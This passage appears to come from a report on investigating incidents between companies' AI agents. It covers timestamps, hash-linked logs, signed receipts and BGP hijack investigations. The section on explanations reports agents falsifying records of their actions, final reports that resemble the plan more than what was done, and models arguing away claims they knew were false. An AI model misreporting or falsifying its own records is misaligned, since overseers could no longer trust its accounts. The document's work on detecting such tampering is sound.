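MCP and A2A set no such limits, and most of the times an investigator needs come from each company's own log. OpenTelemetry's format can record times in nanoseconds, finer than the trading rules require, but a span has no standard field for how wrong the clock may be. An investigator could therefore have an agent's times to nine decimal places without knowing whether they are correct to the second.

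Operators could easily supply that missing figure. Documentation from NTPsec, a project that maintains NTP software, describes a value called *root distance*, the maximum error in a computer's estimate of the time. It equals half the round-trip delay to the primary time source plus an allowance for other errors. With a delay of 30 milliseconds and an allowance of 5, the root distance would be 20 milliseconds. An agent operator could log this value once a minute. The figure still depends on the time source, and Mani and colleagues note that even top-level servers can give faulty times.

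The Commission allows clocks to be off by up to a second for human trading because several events are less likely to fall within the same second, and because people may record a trade some time after agreeing to it. That limit would suit agents less well, even if each one waits several seconds for its model. Two companies' clocks could differ by two seconds, and an operator running 40 agents could log many events in that time.

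Lamport's analysis suggests a better limit for agents. Two clocks have to differ by less than the shortest time a message can take, or a message could appear to arrive before it was sent. If the fastest message between two companies takes 20 milliseconds, each clock should stay within about 10 milliseconds of UTC. That is probably accurate enough for purchasing agents, and it is much easier to achieve than the 100 microseconds required of high-frequency traders.

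### Trusted timestamps

A company with an accurate clock can still write a false time in its log. A trusted timestamp can limit this. The company sends a hash of a record to a time-stamping authority, which adds the time, signs the result and returns it as a token. The authority never sees the record itself. *Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001) states that such a service supports proof that data existed before a particular time. A company can also run its own authority for internal use, but the tokens would be weaker evidence in a dispute with another company.

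Suppose the supplier sends a confirmation in October and gets a token for it one second later. If the retailer claims in November that the supplier invented the confirmation after the dispute began, the token shows that the record existed in October. It does not show that the supplier sent the confirmation, or that the time written in the record is correct.

The token also could not show which of the crossing messages came first. IETF's *Policy Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities (TSAs)* (2003) sets a baseline accuracy of one second or better, and the two messages were at most a fraction of a second apart. A token may state a finer accuracy, but Apple's *rfc3161.asn1*, a copy of the format's definition, marks that field as optional. As with ordinary clocks, the times on two tokens show which came first only if they differ by more than the sum of the two accuracies, unless one authority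 issued both tokens and guarantees their order.

A token shows only that a record existed by a certain time. To also show that the record wasn't finished before a certain time, the company can include in it a value that nobody could have known before then, such as the authority's previous token. If the supplier included a token from 10:00 in its log and had the log stamped at 10:01, it must have finalized the log between those times, give or take the authority's error.

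A dishonest company could still get tokens for two conflicting records and later show only the record that helped it. Hash-linked logs make this harder. They also let one token cover every earlier record in the log, so an operator could request a token every minute instead of one for every message.

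## Checking whether each party's records are complete and true

In the dispute over the canceled order, the supplier's log puts its confirmation 50 milliseconds ahead of the cancellation's arrival. The supplier benefits from that order of events, and it controls the log. An investigator has to consider four possible faults:

| Fault | Example | What an investigator might notice | Safeguard that exposes it |
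|---|---|---|---|
| Missing entry | The supplier's log leaves out the cancellation | The retailer logged a message that the supplier did not | A receipt signed by the supplier, or a separate record of the same traffic |
| Altered entry | The supplier moves the cancellation's arrival to a later time | Two copies of the log differ, or a hash no longer matches | A hash-linked log, if an outsider holds an earlier hash |
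| Entry made up afterwards | In November, the supplier adds an October confirmation that it never sent | No other company has a matching entry | The other side's signature on each exchange, or a trusted timestamp |
| Different versions | The supplier gives the retailer one log and an arbitrator another | The two copies disagree about the same entry | Outsiders comparing signed hashes, or a public log |

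A record can also be incomplete when nobody has cheated. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found this in SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent that accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar rejection left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model. The entries in those records were true, and nothing in them suggested a gap.

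Reading a log closely does not reliably reveal such faults. Dai and colleagues made one careful change to each of 115 agent records and asked readers to identify the altered ones. A Claude model identified 49 percent of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the originals. Panels of three people identified 37 percent and wrongly flagged 10 percent.

### Linking entries with hashes

A hash-linked log makes later changes easier to detect. Each entry gets a hash that depends on both the entry and the hash before it:

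*h*(*k*) = *H*(*h*(*k* − 1), entry *k*)

*H* is a hash function and *h*(0) is a fixed public value. Part of the supplier's log might look like this, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| *k* | Entry | Input to *H* | *h*(*k*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Received an offer for 900 units | *h*(0), entry 1 | `3fa1` |
| 2 | Stock lookup returned 5,200 | `3fa1`, entry 2 | `b07c` |
| 3 | Sent confirmation | `b07c`, entry 3 | `91de` |
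| 4 | Received cancellation | `91de`, entry 4 | `5c28` |

If the supplier changes 5,200 to 480 and leaves the rest alone, anyone who recalculates the second hash will get a value other than `b07c`. Removing or inserting an entry in the middle also breaks the chain. But deleting entry 4, the last one, leaves a valid chain of three entries, so recalculating the hashes won't reveal the deletion.

The supplier can also change entry 2 and recalculate every later hash, because the formula contains no secret. An ordinary computer could redo a million entries in seconds. Signatures don't prevent this if the supplier holds the signing key. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log inside an operator's own systems still requires outsiders to trust the operator.

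The rewrite fails if an outsider already holds one of the original hashes. Suppose the retailer saved `91de` on the day of the dispute. The supplier cannot find different entries that produce the same hash, so it cannot change entries 1 to 3 undetected. It can still change or delete entry 4. A company that gives its latest hash to an outsider every hour has at most an hour to rewrite an entry undetected. Sharing the hash does not reveal the entries unless someone could guess them.

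Companies can keep such a log and still delete old data. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposed system for controlling what agents may do, erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their places in the chain. An investigator could then verify the chain but not read the erased contents.

A valid chain shows that entries have not changed since an outsider received the hash, but not that they were true when the company wrote them. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider, another coding agent, and made aider falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not written. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

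### Receipts signed by both sides

To expose an entry that was false from the start, an investigator needs evidence from someone else. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, designed a system that collects this evidence automatically, for networks whose machines belong to organizations that may not trust each other. Each machine keeps its own hash-linked log and has its own signing key. If the retailer and supplier used the system, they would exchange the cancellation like this:

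1. The retailer logs the cancellation and sends it with a signed copy of the log's new hash.
2. The supplier checks the signature and logs the message together with the retailer's signed hash.
3. The supplier returns an acknowledgment with a signed copy of its own new hash.
4. The retailer keeps the acknowledgment.

The supplier can no longer delete the cancellation, because the retailer holds a signed hash that depends on it. It also can't invent a message from the retailer, because every entry for a received message needs the retailer's signature. Each acknowledgment gives an outsider a new hash, which protects all the earlier entries in the supplier's log.

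If the supplier never acknowledges the cancellation, the retailer can suspect the supplier but has no proof, because the network may have lost the message. PeerReview sends the message again through other machines, called witnesses, and the supplier remains under suspicion until it responds.

### Witnesses and replay

Witnesses also look for machines that keep more than one log. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a server with 10 units of storage that grants 8 units to one customer and 5 to another. Each grant looks correct to the customer who receives it, and the server could keep a separate log for each customer. In PeerReview, both customers forward the server's signed hashes to its witnesses. The witnesses then ask the server for a single chain that contains all of these hashes, which a server with two logs can't provide.

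If the server instead puts both grants in one log, the witnesses can detect this by replay. They start a trusted copy of the server's software from a saved state, feed it the recorded inputs and compare its outputs with the log. The trusted copy would have refused the second grant. Any difference proves a fault, because PeerReview requires the software to be deterministic: the same starting state and inputs must always produce the same outputs. Haeberlen and colleagues needed a 467-line patch to the operating system to make a Linux file server deterministic.

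Signing and checking messages added about 1.5 milliseconds to each call on the hardware of the time. Replay added more overhead. When each file server had two witnesses, and so had to check two others, its capacity fell to about a third of its original level. In an email system with five witnesses per machine, average network traffic rose from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second.

Most of PeerReview would work for agents. Signed hashes, acknowledgments and the search for multiple logs deal with messages, so they work the same whether a person, an ordinary program or a language model wrote the content. The extra 1.5 milliseconds would hardly slow an agent down. Choosing witnesses would be harder, because a witness can read everything it checks. The supplier would not want the retailer to read its agent's instructions, so the two companies would probably need a neutral witness.

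The replay check does not carry over directly to AI agents. PeerReview can handle ordinary random choices by recording the number that started the random sequence, but this may not be enough for a language model. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) notes that model outputs can vary in practice even at a temperature of zero. A witness may also have no copy of a closed model to run. Even with a copy, a different answer would not prove a fault, because one run of the sales agent might propose 880 units and another 900, and both could be consistent with its instructions.

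A witness could still replay the ordinary code around the model, treating each of the model's recorded answers as an outside input. If the purchasing agent's program was supposed to block orders above 800 units, replay would show that the block had failed. Haeberlen and colleagues also suggest checking logs against written rules where a system has them. But neither check can show whether an outside input was true. They give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. A warehouse that miscounts its stock would cause the same problem for the sales agent.

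### Public append-only logs

Two companies that trade directly can exchange signed hashes, but an arbitrator or another customer may never see them. A public log gives everyone the same record to check. The best-known public logs hold web certificates, the digital documents that browsers use to check a website's identity. A certificate authority could issue a website's certificate to the wrong person. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* describes append-only logs of issued certificates. Website owners can search these logs for certificates they did not request, which lets them discover such a mistake, although the logs do not prevent it.

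These logs arrange hashes in a *Merkle tree*. The log's operator hashes the entries, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the hash paired with that entry's branch at each level. For a million entries, this takes only about 20 hashes (2²⁰ is slightly more than a million).

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), a standard the IETF published in June 2026, extends the idea to other signed statements. It is meant mainly for software, where a statement might list a program's components or report a security test. A company signs a statement and sends it to a log service. The service applies its own rules for accepting statements, adds the statement to the log and returns a signed receipt, which anyone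 with the service's public key can check offline. A dishonest company can still register a false statement, but it cannot later withdraw the statement without being noticed.

The log service itself might show different logs to different people, which Birkholz and colleagues call equivocation. One defense is for independent witnesses to sign each new root. A reader who receives a root without their signatures has reason to distrust it.

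The supplier could register its log's latest hash every hour without publishing any business information. The retailer and an arbitrator could then check that they had received the same log. A registered hash would not show that the supplier had logged every message, so the retailer would still need signed acknowledgments from the supplier.

### Signed records of agents' actions

Several projects are adapting these methods to agents. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, in which the service that receives an agent's call signs the receipt. For example, if the purchasing agent sends an offer, the supplier's server signs a record of the time, the type of action, the result, and hashes of the input and output. The server encrypts this record so that only the agent's owner can read it, then sends it to a public log.

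On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. Each receipt was 467 bytes. These times exclude sending the receipt to a real public log, but the service can do that after answering the agent.

No services had adopted Sello when Figuera wrote in May 2026, and services have little reason to adopt it unless a rule or a customer requires it. An agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no receipt. A service could also collude with the agent's operator to sign a false one. A log may return 10 valid receipts while withholding 10 others, so a search that finds nothing suspicious is weak evidence. In a dispute between companies, the encryption could also let an agent's owner disclose only the receipts that help its case.

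Figuera compares Sello with seven similar projects. In most of them, the signature comes from the agent, its platform or a gateway that the operator controls, so the operator could sign a false record. The comparison table marks one of them, Signet, as lacking signatures from the receiving service. That seems too harsh, since Figuera also says that Signet lets a tool's server sign its responses with its own key.

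*aiAuthZ* issues receipts as QR codes, which people can forward as images. In tests, 94 percent still verified after passing through various channels. But the same secret key creates and checks the receipts, so anyone who can check one could also forge one. They would work better inside a company than between two companies in a dispute.

The June version of Hood's draft, which expired on December 3, requires auditors to treat a break in an agent's chain of records as evidence of forgery or omission. The draft does not put the hashes of those records in a public log, so someone who controls the agent's key might be able to rewrite the chain without leaving a break. The rule could also be unfair to a company that loses records by accident.

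In a case constructed for *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), a storage failure destroys the log that should show whether a person approved an email. Zhao treats the approval as undecidable and reports the lost log as a separate failure. An investigator can still ask why the log disappeared, but should not count its absence as proof that nobody approved the email.

### Comparing a log with an independent record

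Another of Zhao's cases shows why signatures are not enough. An agent's log is signed, hash-linked and valid, and it lists three emails with attachments. The mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, recorded four. Checking the agent's log alone would not have revealed the extra email. The agent may have sent it outside its normal path, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account.

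Disproving a claim about an agent is easier than supporting it. One email with no recorded approval disproves the claim that a person approved every email, if the record of approvals is complete. To support the claim, an investigator needs independent evidence of every email the agent sent.

Dai and colleagues tested such a comparison on coding agents. A separate program recorded all traffic between the agent and its model, as well as the processes the agent started and the files it changed. They counted anything missing from the agent's log as an omission and treated anything that appeared only in that log as suspect. They fixed the rules before the runs began. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

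The operator could falsify the independent record too, so Dai and colleagues obtained the model provider's copies of all 708 calls. The copies matched exactly. By contrast, in the 16 agent frameworks they examined, only the agent's own software wrote the record.

Independent records of an incident between companies often exist, because each company keeps its own copies of the messages it exchanged. These copies cannot confirm an event that stayed inside one company, such as an agent reading its own notes. Matching copies also don't prove that a message was true. If the sales agent gave the retailer a false stock figure, both companies' copies would contain it, and only the warehouse company's log could show that it was false.

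### Treating explanations as testimony

Investigators should record an agent's own explanation and check it against other evidence, as they would a witness's statement. In July, OpenAI's agents sometimes falsified records of their own actions, and even an honest explanation can leave out most of what happened.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. The agents' final reports mentioned only about one action in 11. Some omission is reasonable, because a report that listed every file the agent opened would be useless to most developers. It is more worrying that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done.

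Reasoning traces provide more detail, but they may omit what influenced an answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a user's preferences, such as political views, placing the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. When an answer followed the preference, they checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to follow it.

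All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the evidence came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Asking the models to name the source of every relevant fact narrowed this gap for seven models but widened it for four.

The models in this test answered questions of opinion and judgment, so the figures may not apply to purchasing agents. But a purchasing agent also gets much of its information from tools and other companies. If its reasoning never mentions the supplier's claim that stock was plentiful, an investigator should not conclude that the claim had no effect. A mention is better evidence that the agent considered the claim, but it does not prove that the claim changed the decision.

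A model can also reason its way from knowing a claim is false to apparently believing it. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents had to lie or mislead, reveal a confidential reason, or refuse to explain a choice. In the main experiment, 20 agents acknowledged in their reasoning that a claim was false before they sent it. Eighteen of them went on to argue the doubt away, and 12 ended by treating the claim as true. An investigator who read only the end of the reasoning might mistake a lie for an honest error.

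*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes a similar shift when agents are under pressure to finish a task. Their explanations stay fluent but increasingly justify breaking a rule and become less informative about why the agent broke it. Investigators should therefore read an explanation together with the instructions and deadlines the agent had at the time.

Investigators also need to track who wrote each piece of evidence, especially if they use language models to read the logs. Dai and colleagues asked three models to label the passages that supported their conclusions. The models overestimated by 18 to 55 percentage points the share that rested on more than the agent's own words. Ordinary software can use the log's format to label the author of each passage more reliably.

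Suppose the purchasing agent explains that it accepted 900 units because the supplier had 5,200 in stock. Investigators can use the supplier's signed message to confirm that the agent received that figure, and the warehouse company's log to confirm that the lookup returned it. They cannot use either record to confirm that the agent would have refused the order if the figure had been 480.

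## How network operators reconstruct misdirected internet traffic

Network operators also have to investigate incidents that cross organizational boundaries. Unlike companies that run agents, they can check each other's accounts against public archives that none of them controls. Outsiders can often use these archives to identify within hours which network misdirected traffic, but finding out why is harder.

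### How networks announce routes

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, each with a registered number. A network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbors which blocks of addresses it can reach. The neighbors pass the announcement on, and each adds its own number to the front of the path. In 2008, one path to YouTube was:

`3333 3356 3549 36561`

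The last number belonged to YouTube, the *origin* of the announcement. The announcement went from YouTube to network 3549, then 3356, then 3333. Network 3333 belongs to RIPE NCC, the registry that assigns addresses and network numbers in Europe and nearby regions. Traffic for YouTube travels in the opposite direction.

The number after the slash in a block's name is the number of leading bits its addresses share, so a smaller number means a larger block. The block 208.65.153.0/24 contains 256 addresses, and a /22 contains four times as many. If an address falls within two announced blocks, network devices follow the announcement for the smaller one. Anyone who announces a small piece of another network's block can therefore attract the traffic for that piece from every network that accepts the announcement. If two networks announce the same block, other networks often choose the shorter path.

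In a *hijack*, a network announces addresses that it does not control and has no permission to announce. A *route leak* is "the propagation of routing announcement(s) beyond their intended scope", according to the formal definition Herdes quotes in *A closer look at a BGP anomaly in Venezuela*. The intended scope depends on who pays whom. A customer should announce to its internet providers only its own addresses and those of its own customers. If it passes one provider's routes to another, traffic between the two providers may flow through the customer's much smaller network.

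LACNIC's *A Brief History of the Internet’s Biggest BGP Incidents* notes that "hijack" often suggests malice and "leak" an accident, and that experts disagree about which word fits which incident. It is safer to describe what a network announced before using either word.

RIPE NCC's Routing Information Service (RIS) and the University of Oregon's RouteViews project run *route collectors*, computers that record routes but carry no ordinary traffic. Networks volunteer to send their current routes to the collectors, which timestamp and save them. RIS stores a full snapshot every eight hours and the changes in between. Anyone can download the files and reconstruct each contributing network's routes at a given moment.

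### YouTube, February 2008

On February 24, 2008, Pakistan's government decided to block YouTube, and Pakistan Telecom, network 17557, announced a block of YouTube's addresses as its own. Its provider PCCW Global, network 3491, passed the announcement to the rest of the internet. RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking* reconstructed these events from RIS:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Before the incident | YouTube announces 208.65.152.0/22 |
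| 18:47 | Pakistan Telecom announces 208.65.153.0/24, a quarter of YouTube's block |
| 20:07 | YouTube announces the same /24 |
| 20:18 | YouTube announces the two halves of the /24, each a /25 |
| 20:51 | An extra 17557 appears in the paths to Pakistan Telecom, making them longer |
| 21:01 | PCCW Global withdraws Pakistan Telecom's routes |

All three of YouTube's web addresses were in the /24, so networks that accepted Pakistan Telecom's announcement sent traffic for those addresses toward Pakistan Telecom. A second reconstruction, NANOG's *YouTube Hijacked* (2008), found that 97 networks had the false route within about two and a half minutes.

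YouTube's first response put it in competition with Pakistan Telecom for the same block. From RIPE NCC's own network, the shorter path to Pakistan Telecom and the path to YouTube each had four numbers. At 20:51 the path to Pakistan Telecom grew to five numbers, and at 20:52 RIPE NCC's network switched to YouTube.

Routers prefer routes to smaller blocks, so the two /25 announcements would have taken precedence wherever networks accepted them, but many networks reject announcements for blocks that small. When RIPE NCC checked afterward, only 21 of the networks that sent routes to RIS had a /25, compared with 105 that had YouTube's /24.

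RIPE NCC warned that its Routing Information Service could not show how many sites had lost access to YouTube. The service's collectors recorded the routes that networks chose, but not the traffic they sent.

### Telegram, June 2026

On June 16, 2026, India's government ordered a temporary block on the messaging service Telegram because of fraud connected with a medical entrance exam. The carrier Rcom announced Telegram's addresses as its own so it could attract and discard the traffic. *When Local Blocks Go Global* (Madory, 2026) describes how these announcements spread beyond India and disrupted Telegram in other countries.

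The origin, which is the last number in each recorded path, identified the network responsible. Paths to the block 91.108.4.0/22 normally ended in 62041, one of Telegram's network numbers. From 07:17 UTC, some ended in 18101 instead, a number registered to Rcom. Telegram had published signed statements listing the networks allowed to originate its addresses, and Rcom's announcements did not match them. Only 1.6 percent of the sources that Madory's company, Kentik, monitors had the false route to this block, probably because many networks check such statements.

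Telegram then announced smaller blocks and recovered its traffic. At 16:14 UTC, Rcom began announcing those smaller blocks too. *Telegram prefixes hijack by Rcom AS18101* (Bhatia, 2026) used RIS to date Rcom's announcement of another block to 16:14:19. An investigator who looked only at that block would have put the start of the incident about nine hours too late.

Investigators still disagreed about who Rcom's providers were. Madory calls network 15412 its only provider, while Bhatia also counts Tata Communications. Outsiders usually have to infer such relationships from the paths because the contracts are private.

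The routing records also did not show what Rcom intended. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, accused the carrier of sabotage. According to South First's *Telegram founder accuses Reliance of resorting to BGP hijacking* (2026), he suggested a commercial motive, because WhatsApp's owner, Meta, had a stake in Reliance. But Meta invested in Reliance Jio, a different company from Rcom, the former Reliance Communications.

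Madory calls the incident "intentional, but also accidental", meaning that Rcom intended to block Telegram in India but probably not elsewhere. Madory cites Rcom's announcements of the smaller address blocks as evidence of intent. They are good evidence that Rcom wanted to keep Telegram blocked, but weak evidence of what it intended abroad, because Telegram's own announcements of smaller address blocks would probably have restored access in India too, giving Rcom a domestic reason to respond.

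Bhatia argues that someone who wanted to disrupt Telegram abroad would have left Telegram's number at the end of the path, so that the false routes passed other networks' checks. Rcom used its own number, which made its announcements easy to reject and trace. Earlier domestic blocks had also leaked abroad, from Pakistan in 2008, Myanmar in 2021 and Russia in 2022. An accident therefore best explains the spread outside India, but the evidence is indirect. Rcom had made no public statement by June 17, according to Business Today's *Reliance is sabotaging access to Telegram* (2026).

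The technical mistake is also uncertain. Bhatia first suggested that Rcom had pasted Telegram's blocks into a list of its own. A few days later, several other Indian networks were making similar announcements. Bhatia tested a configuration in a lab and concluded in *Telegram BGP hijack due to weird blackholing config* (2026) that these networks had probably reused a defense against floods of malicious traffic, in which a network discards traffic to an address under attack and announces this to its neighbors. The test shows that the announcements could have arisen this way, but confirming that they did would require seeing the networks' own settings.

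On January 2, 2026, Venezuela's state-run internet provider, CANTV, leaked routes. The leak began more than 12 hours before US military strikes on the country, and a newsletter suggested that someone might have exploited it to gather intelligence. Herdes, who works for the internet company Cloudflare, thought a careless configuration was more likely. CANTV had leaked routes 11 times since the start of December. It was also already a provider for the affected network, so a spy would have had little reason to divert traffic that CANTV could already carry. And CANTV had repeated its own network number many times in the path, which a spy would have had little reason to do because it made the route less attractive to other networks.

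Sometimes the network responsible explains what happened. *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026) reports that an error in Cloudflare's automated routing configuration caused a 25-minute leak from Miami. Outsiders could have seen the leak in the archives, but Cloudflare could explain its cause from its own records.

### Checking the origin and the path

*Route origin validation* checks the last number in a path. The holder of an address block publishes a signed *route origin authorization*, which states which network may originate the block and the smallest piece it may announce. Other networks compare each announcement with these authorizations. An announcement is valid if it matches an authorization, invalid if authorizations cover the block but none match, and "not found" if no authorization covers the block. Networks that use the check normally reject invalid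 routes but accept "not found" ones, because rejecting those would cut off every block without an authorization.

An attacker can pass this check by forging the origin. On August 28, 2026, an attacker diverted traffic from Softaculous, which makes software for web hosting companies. Softaculous rented addresses from Hetzner, network 24940. The false announcement had a path ending in `6204 62390 24940`, which made it appear to come from Hetzner. Madory (2026) explains in *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor* that the false /24 was valid because Hetzner's authorization allowed pieces as small as a /24, although Hetzner normally announced a /16.

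*Autonomous System Provider Authorization* (ASPA) is meant to detect such paths. Under the draft standard *A Profile for Autonomous System Provider Authorization* (Snijders, Azimov and colleagues, 2026), a network publishes a signed list of its providers. Other networks can check whether the connections in a path agree with these lists. If Hetzner's list did not include network 62390, a network using ASPA could have rejected the false path. An attacker could try to avoid this by inserting one of Hetzner's real providers between Hetzner and network 62390 in the path, which is why the provider would also need to publish a list.

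The table compares the two checks in recent incidents, assuming that the relevant networks publish their provider lists and others check them:

| Incident | What was wrong | Origin validation | ASPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rcom and Telegram, June 2026 | Rcom named itself as the origin | Rejects the routes | Does not check who may originate a block |
| CANTV, January 2026 | CANTV passed on routes it should have kept from a provider | Accepts the origin | Can reject the path |
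| Softaculous, August 2026 | The path contained a false connection to Hetzner | Accepts the origin | Can reject the path |

According to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes*, 67 percent of routes have origin authorizations. The number of addresses these authorizations cover grew by 10 percent in 2025, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026). Not every network rejects invalid routes, and these figures do not measure how many do.

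ASPA is much less common. Figures posted to the NANOG mailing list show that the number of networks with a published provider list rose from 87 to 556 in 2025, or about 0.5 percent of networks. By February 13, 2026, there were more than 1,000 such lists, according to a post by alexband (2026), who expected major equipment vendors to add support later that year. APNIC (2026), the registry for the Asia-Pacific region, began supporting ASPA in July, and ARIN's *NRO RPKI Program* (2025) reports that all the regional registries had committed to doing so by the end of 2026. The standard was still a draft at the end of July.

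### What the archives miss

Collectors receive routes from only some networks, and each of those networks normally sends only the routes it has chosen to use. When Herdes checked the connection between CANTV and its customer, only 9.9 percent of the available feeds contained it. A connection's absence from the collected data is therefore weak evidence that two networks were not connected.

A route that appears at only one collector can also mislead investigators. In May 2026, a post to the NANOG mailing list (2026) accused network 202734 of hijacking 3,948 address blocks from Chinese carriers and other organizations. A participant explaining the network's configuration replied that a faulty filter had let internal routes reach one public collector but no network that carried traffic. Another participant reported that RIS contained none of the alleged hijacks. The first collector had received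 the routes, but its record was not evidence that any traffic had been misdirected.

Investigators also need to search the whole path, because a suspicious network can appear anywhere in it. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) first looked for address blocks that two suspicious networks had announced as their own, and concluded that the campaign had ended on July 7. A later search for either network anywhere in a path found activity until October 14. From July 19, the attackers had left the real carriers' network numbers at the end of the paths and inserted a false provider instead. BGPKIT could correct its mistake because the archive still contained the original announcements.

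A path is more reliable at the collector's end, because the collector knows which network it is connected to. Farther along, an attacker can insert almost any number. Cloudflare's *Enforcing the First AS in BGP AS_PATHs* describes a false path that placed Cloudflare's own number next to that of a network it had no connection to. Cloudflare could rule out that link because it knew its own connections. Other investigators would have to ask the networks on either side of each doubtful link.

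Even a real connection may not identify the culprit. In July 2025, someone used forged documents and a similar domain name to impersonate a small Indonesian internet provider, and persuaded a multinational company to connect them under the provider's network number. APNIC's *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026) reports that investigators first suspected the provider, then found that it was also a victim and apologized. In the Softaculous case, the most likely source was network 62390, run by the hosting company NexonHost, but Madory could not tell whether someone had broken into it or a customer had exploited its weak security.

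The Softaculous case also shows that tracing a route is not enough to establish what happened to its traffic. The attacker obtained a valid security certificate and sent some customers a malicious software update. Virtualizor's *Security Incident* (2026) explains that the company's logs had no record of the diverted connections because they had gone to the attacker's server. The company reconstructed the diversion from RIS data at 10-minute intervals, but could not produce a complete list of the affected customers.

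Even that reconstruction needed care, because the hijack was still under way when the false route had almost disappeared from the feeds. At 22:00 UTC on August 28, only one of the 368 feeds in RIS contained the route, which had been switching on and off so rapidly that other networks were temporarily suppressing it. Two hours later, 269 feeds contained it.

Announcements also do not record a motive. After the attack became public, a participant on the RIPE mailing list (2026) asked what its purpose was, since there was no obvious financial gain.

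### What agents could borrow

Investigators can reconstruct a routing incident largely because networks have registered identities, announcements carry their paths, neutral observers collect them, and anyone can search the archive. Agents have only parts of this:

| Condition | In internet routing | For agents | What copying it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered identity | A regional registry assigns each network a number | No shared registry; some operators publish signing keys | Little about a company, but possibly the identity of someone who runs an agent at home |
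| Path in the message | Required; each network adds its number | Optional trace headers, which need not name any company | Business relationships, such as which warehouse company a supplier uses |
| Neutral observers | Volunteer networks send routes to public collectors | No common equivalent | Prices, instructions and personal data, if observers received whole messages |
| Shared archive | Anyone can download past announcements | Separate private logs, some kept for only 30 days | The same private content, available to more people for longer; much less if the archive held only hashes |

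The network operators' system of identification would be the easiest part to adapt for agents. A network number identifies an organization, not the employee or device responsible for an announcement. A shared registry for agents could likewise list only their operators. But the 2025 impersonation is a reason to verify who is using a registered identity, as well as who owns it.

The path is harder to get from agents because their protocols don't need it, whereas networks using BGP need it to choose routes and avoid loops. The stock-lookup tool can return a figure without any information about the retailer, so a longer path would mainly benefit investigators. Publishing lists of permitted connections, as ASPA does, would also reveal more about agents than it does about networks. Much of what ASPA reveals is already visible in public paths, but the supplier's choice of warehouse company may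 be secret.

Neutral observers raise the largest privacy problem. Networks want their announcements to spread across the internet, so sending a copy to a collector usually reveals little. But an agent's message is usually for one recipient, so if the retailer and supplier copied their negotiation to a public collector, their competitors could read every offer.

The two companies could instead add a long random value to each message, hash the result, and send a neutral archive only the hash, the time, and a random identifier for each company. If both companies submitted the same hash, neither could later deny having had the message.

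Even this archive could reveal when a company was unusually busy, and someone might use the pattern of a random identifier's messages to work out who was behind it. Restricting access to investigators would reduce these risks, but it would also stop outsiders from checking the record themselves, which they can do with BGP.

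## Why complete logs may not explain a failure between agents

An investigator may not be able to explain what went wrong even with full and accurate logs from every company. This is most likely after an interaction failure, in which harm comes from how several systems respond to one another, even though each may follow its own rules.

In April 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs drove the price of an out-of-print biology book, *The Making of a Fly*, to $23,698,655.93 on Amazon. Used copies cost as little as $35.54. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out what was happening in a blog post, preserved by the AI Incident Database as *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

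Eisen had neither seller's records, but he could see both prices. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. In each full cycle, both prices therefore grew by a factor of:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

After *n* cycles, a starting price of *p* becomes *p* × 1.2684ⁿ. Because the product of the two multipliers, 1.2684, is greater than 1, the price grows without limit, doubling about every three days. With a product below 1, it would have shrunk toward zero. The formula fits the prices Eisen saw. Early on, he recorded a price of $3,536,675.57 for bordeebook's copy, and eight more cycles give about $23.7 million, the peak price.

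Neither rule would have caused this alone. On April 19, profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed it to $134.97. If profnath had then kept its price fixed, bordeebook's rule would have kept bordeebook's price at $134.97 indefinitely.

Eisen could only guess at the sellers' reasons. He thought profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. He suspected that bordeebook did not own the book and charged enough extra to buy a copy elsewhere if someone ordered it. The prices fit both guesses but do not confirm them.

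### A loop behind the growing order

The standing order in the constructed example could have grown in the same way. Suppose the supplier's agent starts each round by reporting demand for the product, which it estimates as 0.9 times the last order to allow for returns. The retailer's agent then orders 1.3 times the reported demand to avoid running out. The order grows by a factor of 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17 each round, so after 14 rounds it is about 9 times its original size (1.17¹⁴ ≈ 9).

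| Round | Demand the supplier's agent reports | Units the retailer's agent orders |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 117 |
| 2 | 105 | 137 |
| 3 | 123 | 160 |
| 13 | 592 | 770 |
| 14 | 693 | 901 |

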